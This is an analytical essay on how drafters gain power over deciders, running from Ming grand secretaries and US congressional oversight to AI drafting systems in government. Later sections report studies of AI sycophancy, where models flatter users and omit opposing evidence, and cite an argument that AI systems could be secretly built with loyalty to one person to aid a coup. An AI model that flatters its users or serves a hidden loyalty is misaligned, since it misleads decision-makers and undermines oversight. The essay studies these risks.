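The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, offers a long test of what happens when a ruler keeps the final decision and others write the drafts. Its founder, Zhu Yuanzhang, inherited a system in which chief ministers ran a central secretariat. In 1380 he accused the senior one, Hu Weiyong, of plotting to overthrow him and had him executed. He then abolished the post and threatened to execute anyone who proposed restoring it.

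This left the emperor to coordinate a dozen agencies himself instead of three. Officials reported to him in written documents called memorials. In one ten-day period late in his reign, he reportedly received 1,660 memorials raising 3,391 separate matters. If he worked twelve hours a day, he had about two minutes for each.

He looked for help before the end of 1380, and in 1382 he appointed a few scholars as grand secretaries. They ranked well below ministers. They advised him and dealt with paperwork, but he ran the government himself until he died in 1398.

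Later emperors were less diligent. By the reign of the Xuande emperor, from 1425 to 1435, memorials from the ministries went to the Grand Secretariat first. The secretaries read each one and pasted a slip with a proposed reply to the front, a practice called *piaoni*. The emperor could approve the reply or write a different one, and only writing in red ink carried his authority. The next emperor took the throne as a young boy and could hardly have written the replies himself. One secretary, Yang Shiqi, served four emperors over some forty years and must have known the business of government better than most of them.

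Niu argues that under this system the draft effectively became the decision, because approving it took a stroke of the brush, while rejecting it meant working out the answer again. Zhang Juzheng's career supports this reading. As senior grand secretary from 1572 to 1582, he largely ran the government for another child emperor, Wanli, and pushed through major tax reforms.

Historians disagree about how typical this was. Some describe the strongest secretaries as chief ministers without the title. The twentieth-century historian Qian Mu emphasised that they had no legal right to such power, which is why many contemporaries regarded Zhang as a usurper. In 1663, Huang Zongxi, a scholar who had lived through the fall of the dynasty, compared the secretaries to clerks who wrote up instructions from inside the palace. He thought the real power of the old chief ministers had passed to the palace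 eunuchs.

The eunuchs complicate Niu's account, in which secretaries write and an emperor signs. Emperors often answered only a few memorials in their own hand and let eunuchs copy the other replies in red from the slips. These eunuchs could delay or change a draft, so a secretary needed allies in the palace. Zhang was allied with the chief eunuch, Feng Bao.

Emperors could also strike back. After Zhang died, Wanli stripped him of his honours and confiscated his family's property. He then spent years trying to make a younger son his heir, but his officials opposed him and he eventually gave in. During and after the dispute, he left many memorials unanswered and many posts empty, which his officials couldn't fill without him.

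The secretaries' power therefore varied a great deal. It was greatest when the emperor was a child or had lost interest, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict, and when the secretaries were on good terms with the eunuchs. The pasted slip gave them influence under every emperor who used it, but it didn't by itself make them rulers.

### Three patterns that AI might repeat

Niu calls the danger to modern governments the "Chancellor Trap". A ruler keeps *auctoritas*, the Roman term used here for the right to decide, but loses *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern. These correspond roughly to formal and real authority. Niu takes one pattern from each of three Chinese dynasties and looks for its counterpart in AI.

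In the oldest case, from 207 BC, Zhao Gao, chief minister of the Qin dynasty, presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials around him what it was. Some said nothing, some called it a horse and some called it a deer, and Zhao later had the last group prosecuted. Niu compares this to *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, which language models can learn from training on people's ratings.

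The comparison is weaker than it looks. The Qin emperor could see that the animal was a deer, but his officials contradicted him to please his minister. A sycophantic system instead confirms what the official using it already believes. She may then make a worse decision, but the decision still follows her own opinion.

Niu's second pattern is control of routing, meaning which information reaches the ruler and when. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang court needed to send military orders faster than its civil service could manage, so emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually began deciding which reports the emperor saw first. If a report of famine reached him only after he had approved a military campaign, the famine played no part in his decision. The cut-off in a drafting system's search can have a similar effect. But the eunuchs also commanded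 the palace armies and put several emperors on the throne, so their control of messages explains only part of their power.

In the third pattern, shown by the Ming slips, a draft becomes the default. This pattern most closely matches a drafting system's finished memo. Niu adds that an official may approve such a memo out of fear of blame, because she alone is responsible if she overrules the system and is wrong, but can point to its good record if she follows it and it is wrong. Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, suggest that people do feel this temptation.

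Following the system doesn't always protect people, though. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented, and the court punished the lawyer. Niu uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure that a machine largely produced. The invented precedents came to light because opposing lawyers looked for them and couldn't find them, but a minister's briefing usually has no opposing lawyer to check it.

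### Do capable governments fail less, or hide it better?

Niu also looked for statistical evidence. If digital administration absorbs problems before they reach the public, countries that put more government services online should have fewer publicly known AI failures. The study covers ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. It measures digital administration with the United Nations' Online Service Index, and publicly known failures with the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports and other public sources.

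The analysis compares each country with itself over time, allows for a steady trend and uses the previous year's index. It also tests whether a more educated population is followed by growth in the share of workers with AI skills. The main estimates are these:

| Outcome | Predictor | Estimate | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skills in the workforce (log) | Education and skills | 0.492 | 0.261 | 80 |
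| Any recorded AI incident that year | Online services | −1.004 | 0.498 | 80 |
| Same outcome, logit model | Online services | −6.337 | 3.190 | 48 |
| Incidents per million people (log) | Online services | −0.018 | 0.124 | 80 |

The UN index runs from 0 to 1. The second row means that when a country's score rises by 0.1, the chance that the database records any incident there the next year falls by about ten percentage points. With only ten countries, this result is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The result from the logit model, which works with odds instead of percentage points, is significant at the 5% level, but that model can use only the six countries that had an incident in some years and none in others.

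The last row is hard to interpret. Niu describes it as the rate of incidents once at least one has come to light, and concludes that digital administration makes failures less visible without making the visible ones less frequent. But ten countries over eight usable years make 80 observations, so the estimate seems to include years with no incident. If so, it can't separate the two effects.

The measures also match the theory only loosely. The UN index rates online public services, which are a poor guide to how ministers get their briefings. The database includes failures by private companies, such as accidents involving self-driving cars. For most of the period, few officials could have used a language model to draft anything.

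Even a perfect estimate would leave open the main question of whether a fall in recorded incidents reflects good government or concealment. Suppose a country has 100 AI failures a year and the public hears about 20% of them, which makes 20 recorded incidents. The number could fall to 10 because there are only 50 failures, or because the public hears about only 10% of the original 100. Niu acknowledges this problem and describes the study as a test of plausibility.

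Niu argues that silence can hide harm, citing the Dutch benefits scandal and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically demanded repayments from welfare recipients and left them to prove they owed nothing. Both happened in countries with highly digital governments and went on for years before the authorities stopped them. These cases show that concealment is possible, but we know about them because they became scandals, so they don't show how common it is. Random audits would be more useful, because if auditors found as many errors in highly digital administrations as in others, while the press reported fewer, concealment would be the better explanation.

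Robodebt also shows human officials controlling what a cabinet knows. The royal commission that investigated the scheme found that papers prepared by officials had misled ministers at the outset about whether it needed new legislation.

### Drafters with careers and drafters without

The Ming comparison holds best where it depends on limited time and effort. A ruler with two minutes for each matter will approve most drafts, whether a scholar or a machine wrote them. A machine can also produce far more drafts than a few secretaries could, so the ruler may have even less time for each one.

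The comparison fits less well on motives. Grand secretaries had careers to advance and factions to look after. Xia Yan, a senior grand secretary, lost the emperor's favour and was put to death in 1548 after his rival Yan Song worked against him. Yan Song then dominated the secretariat until his own enemies brought him down in 1562. Ambition gave these men a reason to slant their drafts, but it also let the emperor control them through promotion and dismissal, and it made their rivals eager to tell him what they had left out.

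A drafting system has no family fortune to protect and doesn't fear dismissal, but Niu's argument still applies because it rests on the effort needed to verify a draft. An official who uses such a system also loses the help that rivals gave the emperor. Weber's rulers could play experts off against each other because the experts disagreed, whereas two ministries that use the same model may receive papers with the same gaps.

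Huang Zongxi described the secretaries as clerks, which may be truer of software than it was of them. He thought the real chief minister was whoever gave the clerks their instructions.

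## The view that the deciding body keeps control

A Ming grand secretary who wanted to keep his post had good reason to propose replies that the emperor would like. Some political scientists think modern government works the same way. They accept that officials write nearly everything a legislature or minister approves, but they think officials write it with the approver's wishes in mind. In their view, a body that can refuse, punish and replace its drafters can control them without drafting anything itself.

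### Writing what the reader will accept

*Anticipated reaction* means adjusting a proposal in advance to the response it is likely to get. Suppose an agency can set the required strength of car doors anywhere from 0 to 100 and prefers 90. The House of Representatives wants 40, the president 50 and the Senate 60. Congress can change the rule by passing a law, but the House, the Senate and the president must all accept it.

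If the agency chooses 90, all three would rather have 60, so they can agree on a law to lower it. If it chooses 60, the Senate already has what it wants and will block any change. An agency that expects this chooses 60. The threat of a vote has therefore moved the rule by 30 points, even though Congress never votes on it.

The agency does best when the House, the Senate and the president disagree. If all three wanted 50, it would have to settle for 50, but if the Senate wanted 85, it could get 85. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, treats this as the main weakness of controlling an agency after it has acted, because the agency is safe from a new law as long as it pleases one chamber or the president. Congress can still punish the agency in other ways, such as refusing to fund a proposal, and officials who go too far risk their programmes and careers.

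The argument is hard to test. A Congress that controls an agency perfectly does nothing, and so does a Congress that has given up.

### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

In the 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States, sued oil companies and cereal makers, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. By 1979 the FTC was the standard example of an agency out of control. The Senate held angry hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped the rule on children's advertising and cut back the agency's powers.

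Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, argued that the FTC had been doing what its overseers in the Senate wanted, until the overseers changed. Many of its most criticised projects had begun in Congress, which was still complaining in 1977 that the agency worked too slowly. After the 1976 election, the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC shrank from fourteen members to six, only two of whom had served on it before. Weingast and Moran measured what members wanted using ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group. These ratings correctly predicted 82% of senators' votes on FTC matters. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38.

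They then compared the ratings with the FTC's choice of cases from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of cases came under a new consumer law on lending, and a smaller share under older laws on textile labels and on protecting small shops. The agency's work followed the subcommittee's wishes even though the subcommittee rarely held hearings about it.

These estimates stop just before the upheaval they are meant to explain. Weingast and Moran predicted that the new subcommittee would bring a sharp fall in lending cases, but their data don't show one. The agency kept to its old direction for about two years, which Weingast and Moran attribute to cases already under way and to a chairman, Michael Pertschuk, who had worked for the old senators. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that the agency didn't anticipate the reaction well enough to avoid punishment.

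Terry Moe, who had also criticised Niskanen's model of the budget-seeking bureau, attacked this theory of "congressional dominance" in 1987. He objected that it covered legislators' goals at length but the agency very little, and that it neglected the president and others who also put pressure on agencies. A widely popular consumer movement could have influenced the senators and the FTC at the same time, without either controlling the other. *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* (2003) adds that American institutions have often changed because the executive acted on its own or fought with Congress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the executive merely serves Congress.

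Even if Weingast and Moran are right, the control they found belonged to a few senators. They acknowledge this, and blame the committee system for making agencies answer to members who may be quite unlike the rest of Congress.

### Waiting for someone to complain

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two methods of oversight to explain how Congress could control an agency its members seldom looked at. In *police-patrol* oversight, members go looking for misconduct, while in *fire-alarm* oversight they wait until somebody complains.

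McCubbins gives several reasons why members prefer alarms. Alarms save time, and a complaint shows that a problem matters to voters, so a member who fixes it can take the credit. Members also don't have to understand the technical details, only whether the agency is serving their interests, and people with something to lose will bring them that information.

For the side-collision rule, this could work well. A carmaker that finds the standard too expensive will tell its senator, and a safety group will object if the standard is too weak. But neither has much reason to mention that the agency never considered redesigning road junctions. The people who would have avoided a crash at a redesigned junction are unlikely to raise it either, because they don't know who they are. So fire alarms protect a deciding body much better against bad proposals than against the omission of good ones.

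They also favour groups that are already organised. McCubbins points out that members of Congress face no political consequences when scattered groups fail to take part, since such groups are unlikely to affect an election. This is a reason to think members keep control, but it is less reassuring for the public.

Oversight that relies on alarms also requires someone to respond to them. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that political scientists knew far less about when individual legislators step in than about the rules that let them do so. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, finds that oversight has a significant effect on agencies, although Congress is poorly designed to provide it.

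### Control through procedure

Congress can also shape decisions before an agency makes them. McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that much of this influence comes from the rules of administrative procedure. For example, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires public notice and comment, an agency can't surprise Congress with a finished policy that already has supporters, and opponents have time to warn legislators.

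Procedure can also favour one side, which the three called "stacking the deck". The clearest example is the burden of proof. American law requires a drug company to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and few new drugs reached the market each year. But a 1976 law on toxic substances let companies sell a new chemical unless the Environmental Protection Agency could prove it harmful. McCubbins wrote in 1999 that the agency had been unable to regulate any of some 50,000 chemicals, apart from those that posed an imminent risk. Congress didn't rule on these products individually, but it largely settled the results by choosing who had to prove what.

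Another of McCubbins's examples concerns drafting. Congress originally required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to have outsiders write its safety rules, but gave it too little money to pay them. The only groups willing to write the rules at their own expense were those with a strong interest in the result, such as consumer organisations and manufacturer-sponsored testing bodies. These groups gained much of the commission's power over its own agenda. In 1981 Congress changed the process, giving trade associations the chance to write voluntary standards. Congress could thus move the power to draft from one group to another, although the example also confirms that this power was valuable.

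Procedures designed to favour certain groups don't always do so. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined how the agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, handled comments on a reform of doctors' fees. The theory predicted that the agency would favour the doctors whom Congress meant to help, but it responded more to the doctors who expected to lose money. The study concludes that this procedure didn't give Congress influence over the reform, not that Congress had none.

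### Why a legislature ties its own hands

In the setter model, whoever writes a proposal can exploit everyone else if a closed rule bars amendments. Yet the House of Representatives, which makes its own rules by majority vote, has often adopted closed rules for its committees' bills. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel 1987) explains this as a way to reward committees for acquiring expertise.

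Suppose the best strength for a car door is between 0 and 100, every value is equally likely, and the current standard is 70. The legislature wants to set the standard at the best value. A committee friendly to carmakers wants it 10 points below the best value, and only the committee can find out what that value is.

If the legislature can amend the bill, it will want to add 10 points to whatever the committee proposes. The committee would expect this and propose a still lower figure, so the legislature can't trust any exact figure. In the model, the committee can credibly convey at most whether the best value is above or below 70. The legislature then sets the standard at 85 or 35, the middle of the remaining range. Under a closed rule, the committee usually gets the standard it wants. That standard is 10 points too weak for the legislature, but it is based on what the committee knows.

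Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas give the following average errors for the legislature. The model squares each error, so large errors count for much more than small ones.

| Gap between committee and legislature | Nobody studies the question | Committee studies it, open rule | Committee studies it, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 833 | 159 | 32 |
| 10 points | 833 | 308 | 153 |
| 20 points | 833 | 608 | 827 |

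The legislature does better by giving up its right to amend when the gap is 5 or 10 points, but at 20 points it should keep that right if the committee would study the question anyway.

A closed rule also gives the committee more reason to study the question. With a gap of 10 points, the study is worth 525 to the committee under the open rule and 780 under the closed rule. If the effort of the study is equivalent to a loss of 600, the committee will do it only under the closed rule.

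On this account, a closed rule is a bargain that the majority can end, and should end when a committee's aims move too far from the majority's. The majority can also change the committee. In the 1970s, after several sessions of Congress had failed to produce a national energy law, the House set up a special committee with extra staff and more moderate members, and restricted amendments to the committee's bill. Many political scientists instead see closed rules as a way for party leaders to protect their own bills from amendments that would otherwise pass.

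A drafting system would change the bargain in the legislature's favour. It doesn't need to be rewarded with influence for studying a question, so the legislature could have the study and keep its right to amend. If the system's proposals were always 10 points too low, the legislature could add 10, provided somebody knew about the error. The system wouldn't respond by going lower, as the committee would.

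### A proposer without a vote

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, prepares EU laws but does not control the outcome. With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose a law, but it has no vote on what it proposes. The elected European Parliament and the Council, in which national ministers sit, must both agree on the final text, and both can amend it.

In *Leading the Band or Just Playing the Tune?*, Amie Kreppel and Buket Oztas compared the Commission's stated priorities with the laws the EU adopted between 2000 and 2011, and used an existing dataset on what each institution wanted. They found that the Commission had comparatively little influence on policy. They call it a "technical" agenda setter, which prepares proposals, rather than a "political" one, which gets the policies it wants.

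In *Power or Luck?*, Oztas and Kreppel (2022) studied how often the Commission succeeds alone by comparing the priorities in its annual work programmes with those published by the Parliament, the Council and the European Council of national leaders. In *European Commission's Agenda-setting Influence*, their summary for the *Journal of Common Market Studies*, they report that nearly 60% of the Commission's priority initiatives from 2000 to 2014 became law. The chance of success fell by more than 30% when no other institution had announced the same priority, and by even more when the Commission tried to take the EU into a new policy area.

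These figures don't show that the Commission is powerless. Almost 40% of the successful initiatives had no explicit match among the other institutions' priorities, so nearly a quarter of all the initiatives on the Commission's list became law without such a match. Kreppel's *The Limitations of the Inside Track* also reports that, over about a decade, only 40% of the laws the EU adopted came directly from the Commission's stated priorities. The Commission apparently wrote many of the others because somebody else wanted them.

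The wording of EU laws gives a different impression. In *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, Laloux and Delreux used a computer to trace the words of 278 laws from 2012 to 2018, all of which the institutions had to negotiate. On average, 62% of the words were already in the Commission's proposal, 33% came from the positions of the Parliament and the Council, and only 4% first appeared in the final negotiations. The Commission's share ranged from 53% in employment policy to 81% in regional policy.

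Both results can be true. A word count doesn't show whether the Commission imposed its wording or guessed what the others would accept. It also leaves out any clause that the Council deletes, and a change to one number can matter more than ten pages left as they were.

*One agenda-setter or many?* (Rauh 2021) looked for signs that drafters guess what will pass by measuring how much the text changed between 2,237 proposals and the resulting laws. Proposals were more likely to survive unchanged when an experienced department had drafted them and the Commission had coordinated them well internally, which suggests that drafters learn what will pass. But proposals also survived more often when they were simpler and when the Parliament was less involved, so their survival could equally mean that fewer people were checking them.

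Blom-Hansen (2019), in *Is the power of the European Commission underestimated?*, argues that the Commission has its own interests and can pursue them informally, for instance by building alliances with outside groups before it proposes anything. He also lists anticipating the Council's wishes as a method, because it shows the Commission how far it can go.

On balance, the European evidence counts against the idea that a near-monopoly on making proposals is enough to control policy. It applies less to bodies with fewer resources. The Council can call on the ministries of every member state, and the Parliament has specialist committees. Oregon's voters had nothing comparable when they voted on school budgets, and a town council that gets all its papers from one drafting system might be more like those voters than like the Council.

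### AI as a junior colleague

Ascher (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, which compares language models to law clerks, junior lawyers and research assistants. The models can review literature, explain concepts, argue both sides of a question and improve a draft. They also make mistakes and tend to tell people what they want to hear, but senior officials have always had to manage subordinates who do that. Ascher proposes safeguards based on how a good manager supervises junior staff.

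Ascher acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A language model has no professional accountability, and managers can't easily check some kinds of work. An agency lawyer can check a rule against one court decision, but checking it against every relevant decision may take as long as doing the research from scratch. Ascher is therefore very sceptical of plans to automate most of the work on any stage of a rule. Agencies are also developing AI tools to sort public comments, which would put software between the people who raise an alarm and the officials who are supposed to hear it.

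The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society because organisations had to change how they worked before they benefited much. They expect AI to spread gradually too, which would give institutions time to adapt. They also think people can keep control by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

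Congress seems to fit this description. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) reports that the House has conditionally approved several AI tools, but people there are still debating how staff should use them. The executive branch has been bolder. Ascher notes that in 2025 the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, proposed using a language model to help rescind half of all federal regulations. If agencies adopt AI faster than the legislators who oversee them, this could increase the advantage that Weber thought officials had over parliaments, even if the technology is normal.

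### A cheap second opinion

AI might also reduce that advantage. A legislator who doubts a ministry's figures has usually had to ask an overworked assistant or a lobbyist. Now she can ask an AI system what the ministry left out and have it draft an amendment she couldn't have written herself.

Zachary Florman, who works for a Democratic member of the House, built a tool of this sort in his spare time. Roll Call reports that it monitors the websites of the House clerk and the majority leader for new bills. It summarises each bill, gives arguments for and against it, and lists page numbers so that users can check the summary. It also flags procedural moves by the majority, such as "self-executing" rules, which change a bill automatically when members vote on the terms of debate. Staff in other offices asked to use the tool, so he turned it into a website. Florman thinks it should not replace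 staff, because AI is not always accurate.

Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in 2025 that he often used AI chatbots for a second opinion. In both cases people consulted AI, but we do not know whether it changed a vote or a policy. Florman's tool still illustrates the argument well, since it helps the minority see how the majority is using its control of the agenda.

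Some theory supports the hope for rival advice. *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* extends Gilligan and Krehbiel's work to committees whose members have different aims. When those aims conflict in the right way, a legislature can learn everything it needs under an open rule, whereas a closed rule always wastes some information. When the advisers share the same bias, no rule gives a perfect result. A second AI opinion should therefore help most when it comes from a system whose faults differ from those of the system that wrote the ministry's draft.

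McCubbins would add that legislators could already get plenty of information from their staff, interest groups and citizens, and that their problem was knowing which of it to believe. A member with two conflicting AI memos about car doors still has to decide which one is right.

### Whom to punish

McCubbins and Arthur Lupia argued that delegation can succeed if the person who delegates can tell good work from bad, or if the person who does the work has a reason to care about the result. Congress relies heavily on the second condition when it threatens an agency's budget, but such threats don't work on an AI drafting system.

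An AI supplier that wants a government to renew its contract will try to fix faults that officials complain about. But it has no such reason to fix a fault that nobody notices, and it may find that pleasing drafts sell better than accurate ones. A single ministry may also be too small a customer to get the changes it wants.

Threats still work on the officials who use the system. The head of NHTSA would have to answer for a bad safety rule no matter who or what wrote it, so she has a reason to stop it before it reaches the Secretary. To do that, she has to read the draft closely enough to find its flaws.

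## The view that power passes to the people who own or instruct the AI

On this view, AI drafting moves power from other people to those who can influence the system before the deciding body sees its work. If the head of NHTSA wants a weak door standard and has told the drafting system to argue for one, she won't check the draft for that slant, because she asked for it.

Three groups could gain power over the agenda. Leaders can use AI to produce drafts without the career officials who stay when governments change. The people who configure a drafting system write its standing instructions and choose the documents it searches. The firm that trains the underlying model affects which ideas the model tends to suggest. Any of the three could, for example, keep the redesign of road junctions out of a memo on side collisions.

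### Leaders who can draft alone

An agency head who wanted a weaker standard used to need her engineers to write it. They would start from the crash data, and might add a stronger option or mention the junctions. They could also work slowly, ask for the order in writing, warn Congress or resign. With a drafting system, she can type in the conclusion she wants and ask for reasons. Her request is about doors and manufacturers' costs, so the system searches for documents that resemble it and builds a proposal from them. Her engineers don't see the proposal until it is finished, and may never see it.

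*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who try to seize power illegally have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers, police and civil servants, and have failed when enough of them refused. A leader who could replace these people with obedient AI systems would no longer have to persuade them. The paper also warns that someone could secretly build loyalty to one person into AI systems that appear to serve the public.

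This argument is about coups and very capable AI, but the same reasoning applies to smaller abuses. Suppose an improper order needs the work of 20 officials, each with a 5% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the leader needs only two officials, the chance falls to about 10%. One refusal may not stop the order, since the leader can ask somebody else, but the official who refused is now a witness.

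Developers could train AI systems to refuse as well, and Davidson and colleagues want them to train systems to refuse to help with coups. Such training would do little to prevent a one-sided memo on car doors, which breaks no obvious rule.

Officials can also do harm by refusing to carry out instructions. The Prussian officials who ignored Frederick the Great's decrees were protecting serfdom. If voters elect a government that promised cheaper cars, staff who delay its proposals for years frustrate the voters as well as the minister. In that case, AI drafting would return real authority to the minister, who already has formal authority, and democratic control is supposed to work that way.

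This is a good reply when the leader's orders are lawful and public, but it overlooks Congress. Legislators have relied on slow and expensive procedures to restrain agencies, and those procedures will be much less of a burden to an agency that can write a 200-page justification in an afternoon. Some legal limits remain. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, discusses the Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini and argues that an agency may not be able to meet its legal duties by merely proofreading a model's output. Courts have not yet tested that argument.

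### Drafts that follow the prompt

A leader who drafts alone with an AI system also loses the colleagues who might have told her she was wrong. The system is a poor substitute for them because it tends to agree with the user, a habit called sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that sycophancy can make a model less cautious about claiming cause and effect when a prompt signals that the user wants policy proposals. The model might then write in a memo that stronger doors will prevent injuries, when the evidence shows only that injuries are less common in cars with stronger doors.

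Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how much a user's views change what a model leaves out. They gave 13 models short descriptions of events with evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing policy, and asked for an analysis. Some prompts added a political profile of the user, an opinion in the user's voice, or both. Three models, two of them also among the 13 tested, then judged the answers:

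| What the prompt revealed about the user | Answer treats one side as the only defensible one | Answer omits one side's facts or arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% | 9% |
| A political profile | 30% | 20% |
| An opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

An opinion in the prompt therefore tripled the rate of one-sided omissions. But models varied widely. Qwen3-32B hardly responded to opinions, and Kimi K2.5 moved away from them, although it responded strongly to profiles. The judges were also imperfect, as their scores for the political lean of 100 answers correlated only moderately with people's scores (0.63).

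A prompt can narrow the options even if it contains no opinion. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test called ELEPHANT, which counts it as sycophancy when a model accepts the user's description of a situation instead of challenging it. This matters for agenda control because an official who asks how strong car doors should be has already excluded changes to road junctions, and a system that accepts her question won't suggest them.

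The best evidence against this worry is an experiment on how people respond to sycophantic advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of choices, such as how to invest money or whether to support a policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the person's leaning. Even so, the conversations moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the reverse.

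This is probably because the chatbot still raised many points people hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann told it to be more sycophantic, the gap grew from 29 to 59 points and the moderating effect shrank, but the advice still didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot.

This is reassuring if a minister consults a chatbot herself. It is less reassuring if an aide does it for her, because in the experiment the person who saw the opposing arguments also made the decision. An aide who wants a weak door standard can read those arguments, delete them and send the minister the rest.

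Prompts can also reduce sycophancy. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped somewhat and sometimes backfired. Sycophancy fell to almost nothing in the six models tested when they were asked to work out what they would have answered if the user had suggested the opposite. But an aide who wants a one-sided memo has no reason to add that instruction, so it would have to come from whoever configures the system.

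### Standing instructions and sources

Most officials who use a drafting system never see its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that accompany every request. Suppose a contractor setting up NHTSA's system adds the sensible-looking line "Recommend only measures within the agency's powers." NHTSA regulates vehicles, so the system stops suggesting changes to roads. The contractor also loads the agency's crash tests and past rules into the system's document collection, but no studies of junction design. Every later memo on side collisions will be about cars, even if the official asks an open question and has no preference.

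The contractor's line affects everyone who uses the system, whereas a human analyst with the same blind spot would affect only the files he handled, and a colleague might notice.

Fu and colleagues ran a similar test, writing a political persona into the system prompts of five models. In three of them, the persona explained 21% to 25% of the variation in the answers' political lean, more than the user's profile did. But it made almost no difference to how far users could then shift that lean. The person who configures a system can therefore set its initial political lean, but users can still change it through their prompts.

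A small change in an AI agent's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), AI agents represented 368 personas in policy discussions, and another model wrote the resulting policy. In a version of the experiment that used only Google's Gemini models, telling an agent to state its persona's preferences in numbers raised the study's similarity score by 2.45 percentage points, while the five models differed by at most 1.28. Differences between suppliers were larger. In the main experiment, agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the most influence on the policy and those running on Mistral Large had the least, so people represented by different suppliers' models would not have had an equal say.

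### What training adds and removes

The firm that makes a model first trains it to predict text from a huge collection, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, the firm teaches the model to give helpful and acceptable answers, partly through people's ratings. Post-training can almost eliminate an idea that appears often in the base model's answers.

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, compared base and post-trained versions of eight model families by asking each version many times for the best way to deal with climate change. Renewable energy appeared far more often in the post-trained models' answers, while social and political change and alternative economic systems appeared less often. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in small base models. An increase of that size would take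 an idea from one answer in ten to about five in six.

Post-training made answers about poverty and homelessness more likely to mention universal basic income and worker retraining, and less likely to mention pension reform and changes to the rules for landlords. The odds that an answer mentioned landlord reform fell by a factor of about 22. A drop that large would take an idea from one answer in ten to one in 200, so a housing minister who asked for the best solution would probably never see landlord reform.

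Many of the prompts asked for a one-sentence answer, which leaves little room for unusual ideas, so asking for ten options might bring some of them back. Asking models to brainstorm before answering restored only a little of the variety in the climate answers.

People who configure a system can't easily undo the effects of its training. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gave models proposed federal rules, asked how each should change, and compared the answers with comments from the public. Only 18% to 30% of the models' suggestions matched a point in those comments. Most models agreed most with government and industry commenters and least with labour unions. Overlap reached 68% with government commenters' claims and fell as low as 26% with unions' claims. Telling a model to answer as a particular kind of commenter didn't remove the skew.

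None of these studies found a firm using its model to win a policy it wanted. A firm can influence thousands of memos by accident, as in the earlier example of the budget drafter, and gain nothing. It acquires power in the ordinary sense once it knows which way its model leans and can decide whether to change that. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the influence was deliberate, because the memos would look the same either way.

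### Fifty bodies and one drafter

A biased adviser does less damage if other places have advisers with different biases. Suppose 50 state legislatures each use a drafting system to propose a budget, and each system has a tilt, the number of points by which its proposals are too high or too low. Across all possible systems, the tilts average zero with a standard deviation of 10, so a tilt of about 10 points either way is typical.

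If the 50 tilts are independent, many of them cancel out. The standard deviation of their average is

10 ÷ √50 ≈ 1.4

If all 50 legislatures use the same system, their errors don't cancel out, and the figure stays at 10. A typical legislature is no worse off than before, but all 50 now make the same mistake, so none can discover it by looking at its neighbours.

Buying from different suppliers helps only as far as their models differ. If the correlation between any two tilts is r, the standard deviation of the average is 10 × √(r + (1 − r)/50):

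| Correlation between systems | Standard deviation of the average tilt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 10 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the average tilt, so it matters a good deal how similar different models' advice is.

AI models also give very similar answers to general political questions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that candidates for the Swiss parliament fill in. The leading models from 19 families had an average agreement score of 92.3% with one another, compared with 88.6% for politicians within the same party. All 66 models fell in a narrow area left of the parliament's centre, and the country where a firm was based made no significant difference.

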